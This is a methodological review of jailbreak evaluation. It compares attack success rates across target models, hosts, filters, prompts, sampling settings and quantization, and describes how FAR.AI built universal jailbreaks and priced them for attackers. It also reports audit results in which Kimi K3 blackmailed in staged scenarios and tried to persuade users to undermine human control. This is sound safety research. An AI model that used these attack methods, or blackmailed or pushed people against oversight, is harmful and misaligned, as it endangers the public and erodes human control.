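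The choice of target can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models. LLM-Adaptive, which combines a template with an automated search, had an average success rate of about 95% on GPT-3.5 and three small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it inside a harmless-looking task, averaged about 81% on the same four models. But LLM-Adaptive succeeded on only 5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0% to o1-mini, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 79.5% and 68.5%. Evaluators who tested only the four older models would have chosen the less effective attack for the two stronger ones.

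Newer models don't always resist attacks better. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 95% of requests to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025. A good target list therefore needs recent models from several developers. Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that half covered neither different sizes nor different versions of target models.

### Eight target lists from 2026

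Eight papers published between March and November 2026 illustrate current practice, but they aren't a random sample, so the proportions are only indicative. Four were discussed earlier. Of the others, *Fair ASR* (2026) gives every attack the same number of calls to the target, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests combinations of attacks and defences, *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) uses detailed feedback from a judge to improve an attack, and *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) turns published jailbreak research into attacks.

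| Paper | Open-weight targets | Their release years | Closed targets | Their release years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Four, 1 to 32 billion parameters | 2024–2025 | None | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Five, 7 to 671 billion | 2023–2025 | Five | 2023–2025 |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* | Seven, 7 to 13 billion | 2023–2024 | None | – |
| *Fair ASR* | Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss | 2024–2025 | Four | 2024–2026 |
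| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 2023–2024 | Three, plus two small ones as a check | 2023–2026 |
| *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* | Three, 7 to 8 billion | 2023–2025 | None | – |
| *Diagnose Before You Refine* | Five, 7 to 9 billion | 2023–2024 | Three small ones | 2025–2026 |
| *For Research Purpose Only* | Qwen2.5-7B, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2024–2026 | Four | 2024–2026 |

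All eight papers include at least one open-weight model from 2023 or 2024, and three still use Vicuna or Llama 2. Only *For Research Purpose Only* includes an open-weight model released in 2026. Five of the eight also test closed models. Papers take months to write, so the newest models often come out too late to be included. *For Research Purpose Only*, from November, describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as among the latest commercial models, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both released several stronger ones by then.

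Evaluators can easily confound a model's age with whether its weights are open. All the open-weight targets in *Diagnose Before You Refine* date from 2023 or 2024, and all the closed ones from 2025 or 2026. This matters little for comparing attacks, which is the paper's purpose, but it makes the results unsuitable for comparing open and closed models.

An average over a target list has a similar weakness, because it depends on which models are on the list. One attack in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* has an average ASR of 59.2% when it uses all its allowed queries. The six results are 100% each for Vicuna, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, 44% for Claude Sonnet 4, 9% for GPT-4o and 2% for Llama 2. Adding two more models as weak as Vicuna would raise the average to 69% without any change in the attack.

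One recent model cannot represent all open-weight models. *aiXamine* (2026), a leaderboard of open-weight and closed models, scores resistance to jailbreaks out of 100. Qwen3.5-27B scores 99.5 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 51.8, while Claude 4.5, the highest-scoring closed model, scores 98.5. These tests did not use the weights to attack the models, so they leave out the easiest ways to break a downloaded copy.

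### How FAR.AI built its leaderboard

The AI Security Leaderboard from FAR.AI, a research non-profit, avoids the problem of old targets. Timm and colleagues compared the flagship models of four companies through their APIs: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They ran the tests in one week at the end of June and another in mid-July 2026, and also tested three predecessors. All the targets are closed, and the leaderboard measures the complete services.

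The attacks are built from 67 parts. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for example by placing it in a document for the model to complete. Another 21, such as a persona or an invented record of earlier compliance, strengthen an attack without carrying the request. The rest are 17 ways to encode or convert the text and six fixed follow-up messages. A computer assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer wrote another 500 by choosing parts that tend to work. Both sets cover the 23 core strategies about evenly.

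Each combination had to work on a range of harmful goals. The 360 goals were divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that would be harmful whatever the user's stated intention, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half were simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose, which specialists did not review.

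The test depended on several open-weight models, although none appears on the leaderboard. A copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its refusals disabled wrote most of the candidate goals, and the checklists for judging responses were drawn from its answers. Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 rated the technical goals. FAR.AI used open-weight raters because closed models often refused the task.

Running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 goals and four models would have taken about 2.2 million attempts. FAR.AI instead used a three-stage filter for each combination, model and domain. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight goals, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. Only combinations that passed both stages were tested on all 72 goals in the domain. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of these (75%).

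The first stage is worth the 240,000 attempts it needs. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing it, compared with a 0.5% chance for one with a true success rate of 10%.

### What the search found

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
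| Average spending per jailbreak in the random search | None found | None found | $278 | $58 |
| Estimated cost for an attacker, chemical | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | $307 | $102 |
| Estimated cost for an attacker, biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Estimated cost for an attacker, cyber | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | $581 | $206 |

The counts in the first two rows include any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. The gap between the two weaker models and the two stronger ones is far too large to be due to chance, and so is the gap between Grok and Gemini in the random search.

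Expert combinations were universal far more often than random ones, at 77% versus 6.3% against Grok 4.5 and 46% versus 1.8% against Gemini. The expert mostly found better attacks on the same weak points, since both kinds of combination did best in the same domains. But the expert found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. None was found for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either.

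Grok 4.5 was not clearly safer than Grok 4.3, the version it replaced, although a comparison restricted to biology would have shown a clear improvement. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. The random search also found more overall on Grok 4.5.

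### Turning a search into a price

FAR.AI reports two kinds of cost, so its figures for the same model differ widely. The simpler one divides what FAR.AI spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. At $58 each, the 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 imply total spending of about $3,700.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to make sure that it works reliably. The second measure estimates the cost for such a person, who tries combinations in random order, screens each one cheaply and then tests the promising ones more thoroughly:

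$$\text{cost} = \bar c \times \big[K_1 + \bar s\,(K - K_1)\big] \times \frac{n}{\sum_v w_v} \times R$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of an attempt, $K_1 = 8$ is the number of attempts in the screening, and $\bar s$ is the average chance that a combination passes it. The full test uses $K = 103$ attempts, which FAR.AI chose so that the test can usually distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. There are $n$ combinations, and $w_v$ is the probability that combination $v$ passes both the screening and the full test. The factor $R$ is at least 1 and raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

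Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 5% of combinations pass the screening and one in 100 passes both tests. The attacker averages $8 + 0.05 \times 95 = 12.75$ attempts per combination and tries about 100 combinations, which costs about $64. If $R$ is 2, the cost doubles to about $128.

When FAR.AI varied its assumptions, the estimated costs changed but the ranking of the models stayed the same. If the attacker skips the screening, the median cost over the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they leave out account bans, which could stop somebody who sends hundreds of obviously harmful requests.

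Where the search found no jailbreak, FAR.AI gives a lower limit of about $14,200 on the cost of finding one. This relies on a standard statistical rule that if none of 1,000 random tries succeeds, the true success rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%. The limit is the same for every model and domain without a success, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to jailbreak. It also applies only to this search method. A 0.3% success rate across more than 100 million valid combinations would still mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks, and an attacker with a better method might find one for much less.

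FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that obtained harmful information in every domain. This goes further than the technical report, in which $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak for biology. The announcement also gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain, which is the same kind of average. The estimate for a single attacker in that domain is $206.

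### How far to trust the ranking

GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, scoring each for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content. To check its scores, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand, then re-examined every disagreement without seeing the earlier verdicts.

| Model whose answers people labelled | Failures that the judge counted as successes | Successes that the judge missed |
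|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | No successes in the sample |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | No successes in the sample |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

The judge rarely counted a failed attack as a success, so the jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini are probably real. It missed successful attacks at similar rates on the two models, so these errors can't explain the difference in their results. Results showing zero successful attacks are harder to check. The sample contained no successful attacks on a Claude or GPT model, so it is unknown how often the judge would miss one. The sample also didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5.

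The judge's misses also make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the judge missed successes at its overall rate of 23.6% for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of goals to register at 75%. The true requirement is probably lower, because FAR.AI deliberately included many recorded failures in the sample, which can inflate the miss rate. In biology, where the miss rate was highest at 33%, a jailbreak that worked on every goal would register at only 67% and fail. Grok 4.3's ten biology jailbreaks show that passing was possible, but the lack of biology jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

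Filters are a more likely explanation for the biology results. FAR.AI sent every goal to every model without a jailbreak and recorded how often the API rejected the request before the model wrote anything. All four services' APIs rejected more than 80% of biology requests. Anthropic's rejected every request in all five domains. OpenAI's rejected most biology and cyber requests but almost none of the chemical ones, which GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused. The leaderboard gives Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same result, although they seem to be protected in different ways. Fable 5's result is strong evidence about Anthropic's service but very weak evidence about the model's own refusals.

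The largest gap is that FAR.AI did not test adaptive attacks, which keep changing a prompt in response to the target's behaviour. It left them out because a separate search for each case would have cost too much. It acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore helps the two leaders most. The omitted methods include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search that had already beaten Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

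Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They present the test as a minimum standard, so the exclusions are reasonable. A service that fails against recombined public techniques has a serious problem regardless of how it would handle an adaptive attack, but passing is much weaker evidence that a service is safe.

### Matching the targets to the question

| Question | Suitable targets |
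|---|---|
| Is a new attack better than older ones? | Recent models from several developers, plus one older model, with every attack rerun on each |
| Why does a jailbreak work? | Open-weight models, preferably with public training data |
| Does a defence help? | The same weights with and without the defence |
| What can a customer get from a service this month? | The hosted service with its normal filters, on a recorded date |
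| Which provider has the strongest safeguards? | Each provider's current flagship, under the same attacks and in the same weeks |
| What could a determined attacker get from any available model? | Capable open-weight models with their refusals removed, and the weakest hosted services |
| Do public weights make a model easier to jailbreak? | Open-weight and closed models of similar age or capability, first under the same attacks and then with those that need the weights |

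FAR.AI's list works well for comparing providers, but less well for supporting the claim in the announcement's subtitle that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. The leaderboard covers four closed services, and the weakest of them may be safer than the weakest capable model an attacker can get. An attacker blocked by Anthropic's filters can switch to Grok, but can also download DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which FAR.AI had found easy to jailbreak two months earlier.

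Testers who can test only a few models could choose them by behaviour. Helm and colleagues grouped 82 models from 24 providers by how similar their answers were and picked a representative from each group. Developing defensive prompts on three representatives was enough to get most of the benefit for the whole population. Nobody has shown that three would be enough for comparing attacks, but the method is a better starting point than copying the list of targets from an earlier paper.

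*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that studies of closed models include at least one open-weight model as a baseline. The paper is about research on programming, but the advice also suits jailbreak studies, because other teams can then rerun at least the open-weight part and check whether the attack and the judge behave as reported.

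## How hosting and settings change one model's result

Adding an open-weight model to a study helps other teams repeat it only if they can recreate the set-up. Many people use these models through hosting companies, whose services differ. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that 23 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. They argue that a customer uses a "service object", which depends on the host, connection, usable input length and date as well as the model version. They measured price and speed, not refusals, and their employer benefits from this view because it routes requests between hosts. If each of the 23 hosts offered two reasoning levels and two levels of numerical precision, one model name would cover 92 possible test objects, even without counting different system prompts.

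### Filters that the host adds

A host can put a filter in front of an open-weight model. Agarwal encountered one while auditing Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, where most harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, returned empty answers. Counting those as refusals gives K3 a refusal rate of 70% on the harmless prompts, compared with 4% on another host without the filter. Empty answers can also come from technical faults, since Li and colleagues list empty error messages among the defects of hosted services. A tester who saves only the verdicts can't tell later whether a recorded refusal came from the model, a filter or a fault.

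Filters also complicate comparisons between closed services. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent identical prompts about biological research to 18 models and found refusal rates up to 94.5 percentage points apart. The high rates were concentrated on Anthropic's API, where almost all strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code. The researchers therefore attribute the gap to the access path rather than the weights. This is the safer reading because they tested only the complete service.

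### System prompts

A system prompt that has nothing to do with safety can change the result of a jailbreak. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, from August 2026, treats the attack success rate (ASR) as a function ASR(m, a, s) of the model, the attack and the "operational state" that earlier instructions create. The researchers prepared jailbreaks against seven small open-weight models in their default state. They then sent the same jailbreaks to these models with a system prompt that assigned a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. They had the models always output the most probable token, so that random sampling would not affect the comparison.

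Under one attack, the conscientious personality raised Llama 2 7B's ASR from 2% to 58%. It added four percentage points under one of the other two attacks and none under the other. Personalities can also lower ASR. Under another attack, one of them reduced Llama 3.1 8B's ASR from its default of 54% to 2%. Everyday role prompts also shifted Llama 2 13B's ASR in both directions from its default of 14%. A "philosophy tutor" prompt added 50 points and a "performance engineer" prompt subtracted ten.

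In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities gave a higher ASR than the default. If the default and the five personalities were interchangeable, one of the five would have the highest ASR five times out of six, or in about 17.5 of the 21 combinations. The count therefore shows that the default is rarely the worst case, but not that personalities generally weaken refusals.

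The paper also proposes a measure of how much a model's ASR depends on its state:

$$\text{SSI}(m,a) = 1 - 2\,\text{Std}_{s}\big(\text{ASR}(m,a,s)\big)$$

A value of 1 means the ASR is the same in every state. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly equal default ASRs under one attack, at 88% and 90%, but scored 0.88 and 0.62 on this measure. With the personalities, Llama 3's ASR ranged from 72% to 84% and Llama 3.1's from 38% to 86%. The effects may differ in size in current flagship models, since all seven targets date from 2023 or 2024.

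### Chat templates

Someone who runs the weights locally also controls the chat template, the markers that separate messages and show who wrote them. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, mainly studied how training a small model on a larger one's outputs affects refusals. Their baseline measurements also show the effect of removing parts of the template from an unchanged model. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) on HarmBench requests.

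| Model | Full template | Without role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

All three models complied more often without the full template, probably because their developers had trained them to refuse in that format. Gemma and Qwen complied even more often when the template lacked only its role markers than when there was no template at all. A tester could get the markers wrong without noticing, because the model still answers, and then mistake the resulting ASR for a weakness in the model.

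### Reasoning levels

Many services let the caller choose how much a model reasons before it answers, but more reasoning has not consistently made models harder to jailbreak. It could help a model recognise a harmful request, and gpt-oss-120b resisted prefilled openings much better with its reasoning than without it. However, *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested gpt-oss at low, medium and high effort, and two of its three attacks had ASRs above 85% at every level. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), an attack on GPT-5-mini worked better at low effort than at minimal or high effort, though the test used only 50 requests. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found models easier to jailbreak with reasoning switched on.

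Differences between the attacks may explain part of the disagreement. The first two papers tested attacks that exploit the reasoning itself, so longer reasoning won't necessarily help against them. If a paper doesn't report its reasoning setting, readers can't correct for it, because the same setting can make a model more or less vulnerable depending on the attack.

### Sampling settings

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plainly harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge labelled every answer a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests produced answers with different labels.

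Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between runs. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the processors' arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge. The changes were concentrated in unclear cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

These changes affect a list of the requests that broke a model more than its average ASR, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and ten when combining temperatures. These samples are enough to find a model's usual answer, but they may miss a rare unsafe answer that an attacker could get by repeating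 the request.

### Numerical precision

Hosts and hobbyists often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format for six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In the GGUF family of formats, versions with roughly eight to four bits per weight changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.7 percentage points. The 4-bit formats AWQ and GPTQ changed it by as much as 57 and 51 points, respectively. Describing a tested model only as "4-bit" is therefore not enough.

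An ordinary quality check might not reveal the drop in refusals. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusals fell by more than ten points while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or rose.

AWQ doesn't always weaken refusals, however. In *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of unsafe requests at its original precision, 11% in AWQ and 19% in a plain 4-bit format. With 300 requests per version, the rise to 19% could easily be due to chance. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's measured compliance rose from 57% to 78% in the plain 4-bit format, but the share of its answers that were repetitive nonsense also rose, from 3% to 42%, so some of the apparent compliance may be text that the judge didn't recognise as a refusal.

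Earlier studies also disagree about compression after training, according to the review in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026). Results cannot be reliably corrected for compression, so testers need to run the model in the format that the people they are concerned about will use. For Kimi K3, that format may already be 4-bit, because Moonshot's official weights use MXFP4.

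### Whether the host serves the model it names

All of this assumes that the host runs the model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that hosts have a financial reason to substitute a smaller or compressed model, which costs less to run. The problem also affects closed models when researchers buy access from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such resellers, whose services appeared in 187 research papers.

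The researchers audited 24 endpoints at three of the resellers with a fingerprinting test, which identifies a model by its answers to chosen questions. Eleven failed, including two sold as GPT-5 that answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the test wrongly flagged 3% of the cases where the model was the one claimed and missed 5% of the substitutions.

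A reseller can pass the fingerprint test and still produce different results from the official API. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average harmfulness score of 0.90 on Google's API and about 0.67 at all three resellers, although the fingerprint matched each time. Different settings or an added filter could explain this, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A study that used one of these resellers would have made Google's model look safer than it was. In other cases, a reseller's score was higher than the official one.

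Outside checks cannot always establish which model a host is running. A host that keeps its temperature secret can blame a poor score on the temperature instead of a swapped model, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could detect a 4-bit version sold as a 16-bit one, but for some models it needed the right test questions. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) considers a host that recognises likely test traffic and sends only that to the genuine model. Anyone with enough hardware can avoid these problems by running an open-weight model from a verified file.

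### The Kimi K3 audit

Agarwal, of Anzen Research, ran the same tests on K3 in two configurations. The first used Moonshot's service through OpenRouter, with the service's filter and K3's reasoning on. The second used Together, a hosting company that ran the official weights without a filter, and Agarwal turned reasoning off.

| Measure | Moonshot, filter and reasoning on | Together, filter and reasoning off |
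|---|---|---|
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Attempts to persuade users of plainly harmful views | 0% | 58% |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the judge |
| Honesty score under pressure | 0.94 | 0.51 |

With 100 runs per configuration, the difference in blackmail rates is too large to be chance. It also changes how K3 compares with GPT-4o, which blackmailed in 13% of runs. K3 looks safer than GPT-4o in the first configuration and less safe in the second.

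The audit can't show which setting caused the differences, because the host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed together. Agarwal's discussion nevertheless attributes the changes in honesty and blackmail to reasoning. Only the refusals of harmless prompts can be traced to the filter with much confidence, because the empty answers are direct evidence of blocking. Running K3 on Together with reasoning on would have helped test whether reasoning explains the gap in attempts to persuade users. A rate still near 95% would have ruled reasoning out, while a drop to about 7% would have shown that reasoning alone could explain the gap.

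This is also the work of one author, and the tables don't always agree with the text. The text reports a blackmail rate of 4% for the first configuration and 22% to 26% for the second, across two judgements. The appendix describes 22% to 26% as the spread between the configurations. For XSTest, the text reports that the unfiltered weights refused 4% of safe prompts and 86.5% of unsafe ones, compared with 70% and 98% through Moonshot. The appendix gives 98% for safe prompts and 44% for unsafe ones, which matches neither pair. The limitations section has a heading but no text. Anyone who wants to use a figure should first check it against the published logs, where they exist. The logs for K3's knowledge tests are missing.

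In the audit's one test of jailbreak resistance, K3 scored 0.048, close to GPT-4o's 0.053 (lower is safer). Agarwal doesn't say which configuration produced K3's score, so we can't tell from it how the settings affect jailbreaks. The large differences between configurations were in persuasion, blackmail and honesty. We can't infer from them how jailbreak results would differ, but they are a reason to test jailbreaks in both configurations.

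### Why government testers switched safeguards off

In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared K3's skill at cyberattacks with that of closed US models. They used different settings from those customers get, and say they disabled the US models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and measure maximal capability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). AISI gives much the same reason in its *Incident Report* for its own testing under "deliberately permissive conditions".

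If the safeguards had stayed on, a blocked task would have looked like one the model couldn't do. In Agarwal's audit, a filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions given to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model scored 65.1% on the rest but only 26.4% overall, about what guessing would achieve with four options.

With safeguards off, the leading US models achieved arbitrary code execution in an average of 20 out of 41 exploit tasks, while K3 did so in none. K3 scored 32% on the whole benchmark, which also credits partial progress. The comparison is limited because K3's hosting arrangement allowed only some of the tests, and K3's overall capability estimate rests on this one benchmark.

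These results are weak evidence of how well each model is protected against misuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the abilities that the test found in the US models as nearly impossible to reach through public interfaces. If a closed model can do 80 of 100 harmful tasks but its filters stop 95% of those, an attacker can complete only four. An open-weight model that can do only 32, with nothing to stop it, lets the attacker complete all 32. The 80 and the 95% are invented, and measuring how much the filters stop would require a separate test with the safeguards on. For K3, the two kinds of test would probably give similar results, since its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

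### What a report has to state

A model name and an ASR aren't enough for another team to repeat a test. The report also needs the following details.

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and for downloaded weights the file's fingerprint |
| Host | The company and endpoint, any reseller or router in between, and the dates of the test |
| Filters | Which filters were on, and how the tester scored blocked and empty answers |
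| Prompt format | The full system prompt and chat template |
| Reasoning | The level, and whether the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer |
| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling rules, maximum answer length, number of attempts and how the tester combined them |
| Precision | The format as well as the number of bits, and the software that ran the model |

A report should give the value of each setting instead of writing "default settings", because defaults differ between hosts and can change. Agarwal reasonably left the sampling settings at the providers' defaults to reflect normal use, but another team can't reproduce the setup without the values. If a provider keeps a value secret, the report should say so.

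*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best version of an attack failed on some requests where other versions succeeded, and recommends reporting results across versions. The same reasoning applies to the target's settings. For a hosted model, a tester could report results for both the service as ordinary customers receive it and the least protected configuration they can select. With open weights, the tester can also change one setting at a time and publish the ASR for each, along with the model's answers so that others can judge them again.

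## When attack success rates can be compared

Two teams' ASRs may not be comparable even if both teams record every test setting. If one team counts a request as a success when any of 100 answers is harmful, and the other collects a single answer per request, the first will usually report a higher ASR even for the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set out the conditions under which a difference between ASRs supports a conclusion about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. They argue that many published comparisons don't meet these conditions.

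### What an attack success rate estimates

They start with an example from medicine. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. A doctor wants to know about future patients, so the figures matter as estimates of survival in a wider population. If the first figure measured survival over two years and the second over three, comparing them would be little help in judging which treatment is better, however many patients took part.

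An attack success rate (ASR) estimates an underlying probability, $\alpha$, which depends on three choices. The success criteria $s$ define which answers count as harmful. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ defines which harmful requests matter and how common each kind is. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. In a test, a judge $J$ approximates the criteria, and a finite list of requests approximates the distribution.

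The conditions include the number of attempts, so the phrase "attack success rate" can refer to at least two quantities:

$$\alpha_{1} = P_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(R;P)=1\big], \qquad \alpha_{K} = P_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{k \le K} s(R_k;P)=1\Big]$$

Attack success rate (ASR) can mean the probability that one answer to a randomly chosen request is harmful, or the probability that at least one of $K$ answers is. Papers also differ in how they combine results from different versions of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested nine versions of PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, on Mistral-7B. The average version succeeded on 39.7% of requests and the best on 69%, while at least one version succeeded on 88%. A paper could correctly report any of these three figures as PAIR's ASR.

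A sound comparison requires what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the difference between the two values of $\alpha$ would answer the question being asked. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own $\alpha$. Confidence intervals don't establish either requirement, because they only describe random variation.

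Running an identical test on both targets doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If one developer has trained its model on the test's requests, the test no longer measures the same thing in both models. An identical test isn't always necessary, either. A study of toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French, but can compare the results if both versions use the same definition of toxic speech.

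### Best of 392 against a single answer

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on generation exploitation, an attack that varies the sampling settings without changing the request. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, which uses a model's weights to search for character strings. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

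For each request, one attack drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the answer that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed only that one. GCG ran for 500 steps and then drew one answer.

The number of answers can produce a gap like this by itself, just as an attacker can get past a refusal by repeating the request. If each answer succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $K$ answers fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

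$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If each answer succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the probability of at least one success in 392 answers is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$, although the chance of success on any one answer is still 1%.

When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, the ASR for single answers was about 20% under nearly all the settings. GCG's ASR was 31%, so GCG looks like the stronger attack when both get one answer, though the comparison is rough because the rerun used a different numerical format. They suggest a fairer test in which GCG also gets 392 tries, using strings from different steps of its search.

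In the rerun, raising the temperature barely changed the ASR for single answers, except at the highest values, but greatly raised the ASR for the best of 49. To see how this can happen, suppose that at a low temperature two out of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do. The ASR is then 20% for both one answer and the best of 49. If a higher temperature gives all ten requests a 20% chance of success, the ASR for one answer remains 20%, but the ASR for the best of 49 rises to almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. The chance of success fell for many requests, while for others it rose from around zero.

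### Predicting the effect of more attempts

Because requests differ in difficulty, putting the average success rate into the formula for repeated attempts gives the wrong answer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities that has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. For a large number of attempts $N$, this gives

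$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter $a$ controls how fast the ASR approaches 100%. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 4$, values from one of their simulations, the average request succeeds on 9% of single attempts. The ASR is about 74% after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000. Applying the simple formula to the 9% average would predict more than 99.9% after only 100, because it ignores the requests that almost never succeed.

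A tester can use this to estimate what a persistent attacker would achieve. After measuring $\text{ASR}_n$ with $n$ attempts per request and fitting $a$, the tester calculates

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

If the ASR is 60% after 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4, the predicted ASR after 1,000 attempts is about 84%. Across three attacks, two judges and two targets (the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and the closed GPT-4.1-mini), predictions from 100 attempts differed from the measured ASR at 1,000 by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request separately gave an error of 12 points, because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. The fitted values apply only to the attack, target, judge and requests that produced them.

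More attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. *Fair ASR* compared TAP, which uses a second model to search for better prompts, with best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded more often after five calls to the target (60.5% against 43.5% for best-of-N), but less often after 100 (91.5% against 96.0%). Comparing attacks at the same number of calls is better than comparing them at different numbers, but showing how success rates change as calls increase is more informative.

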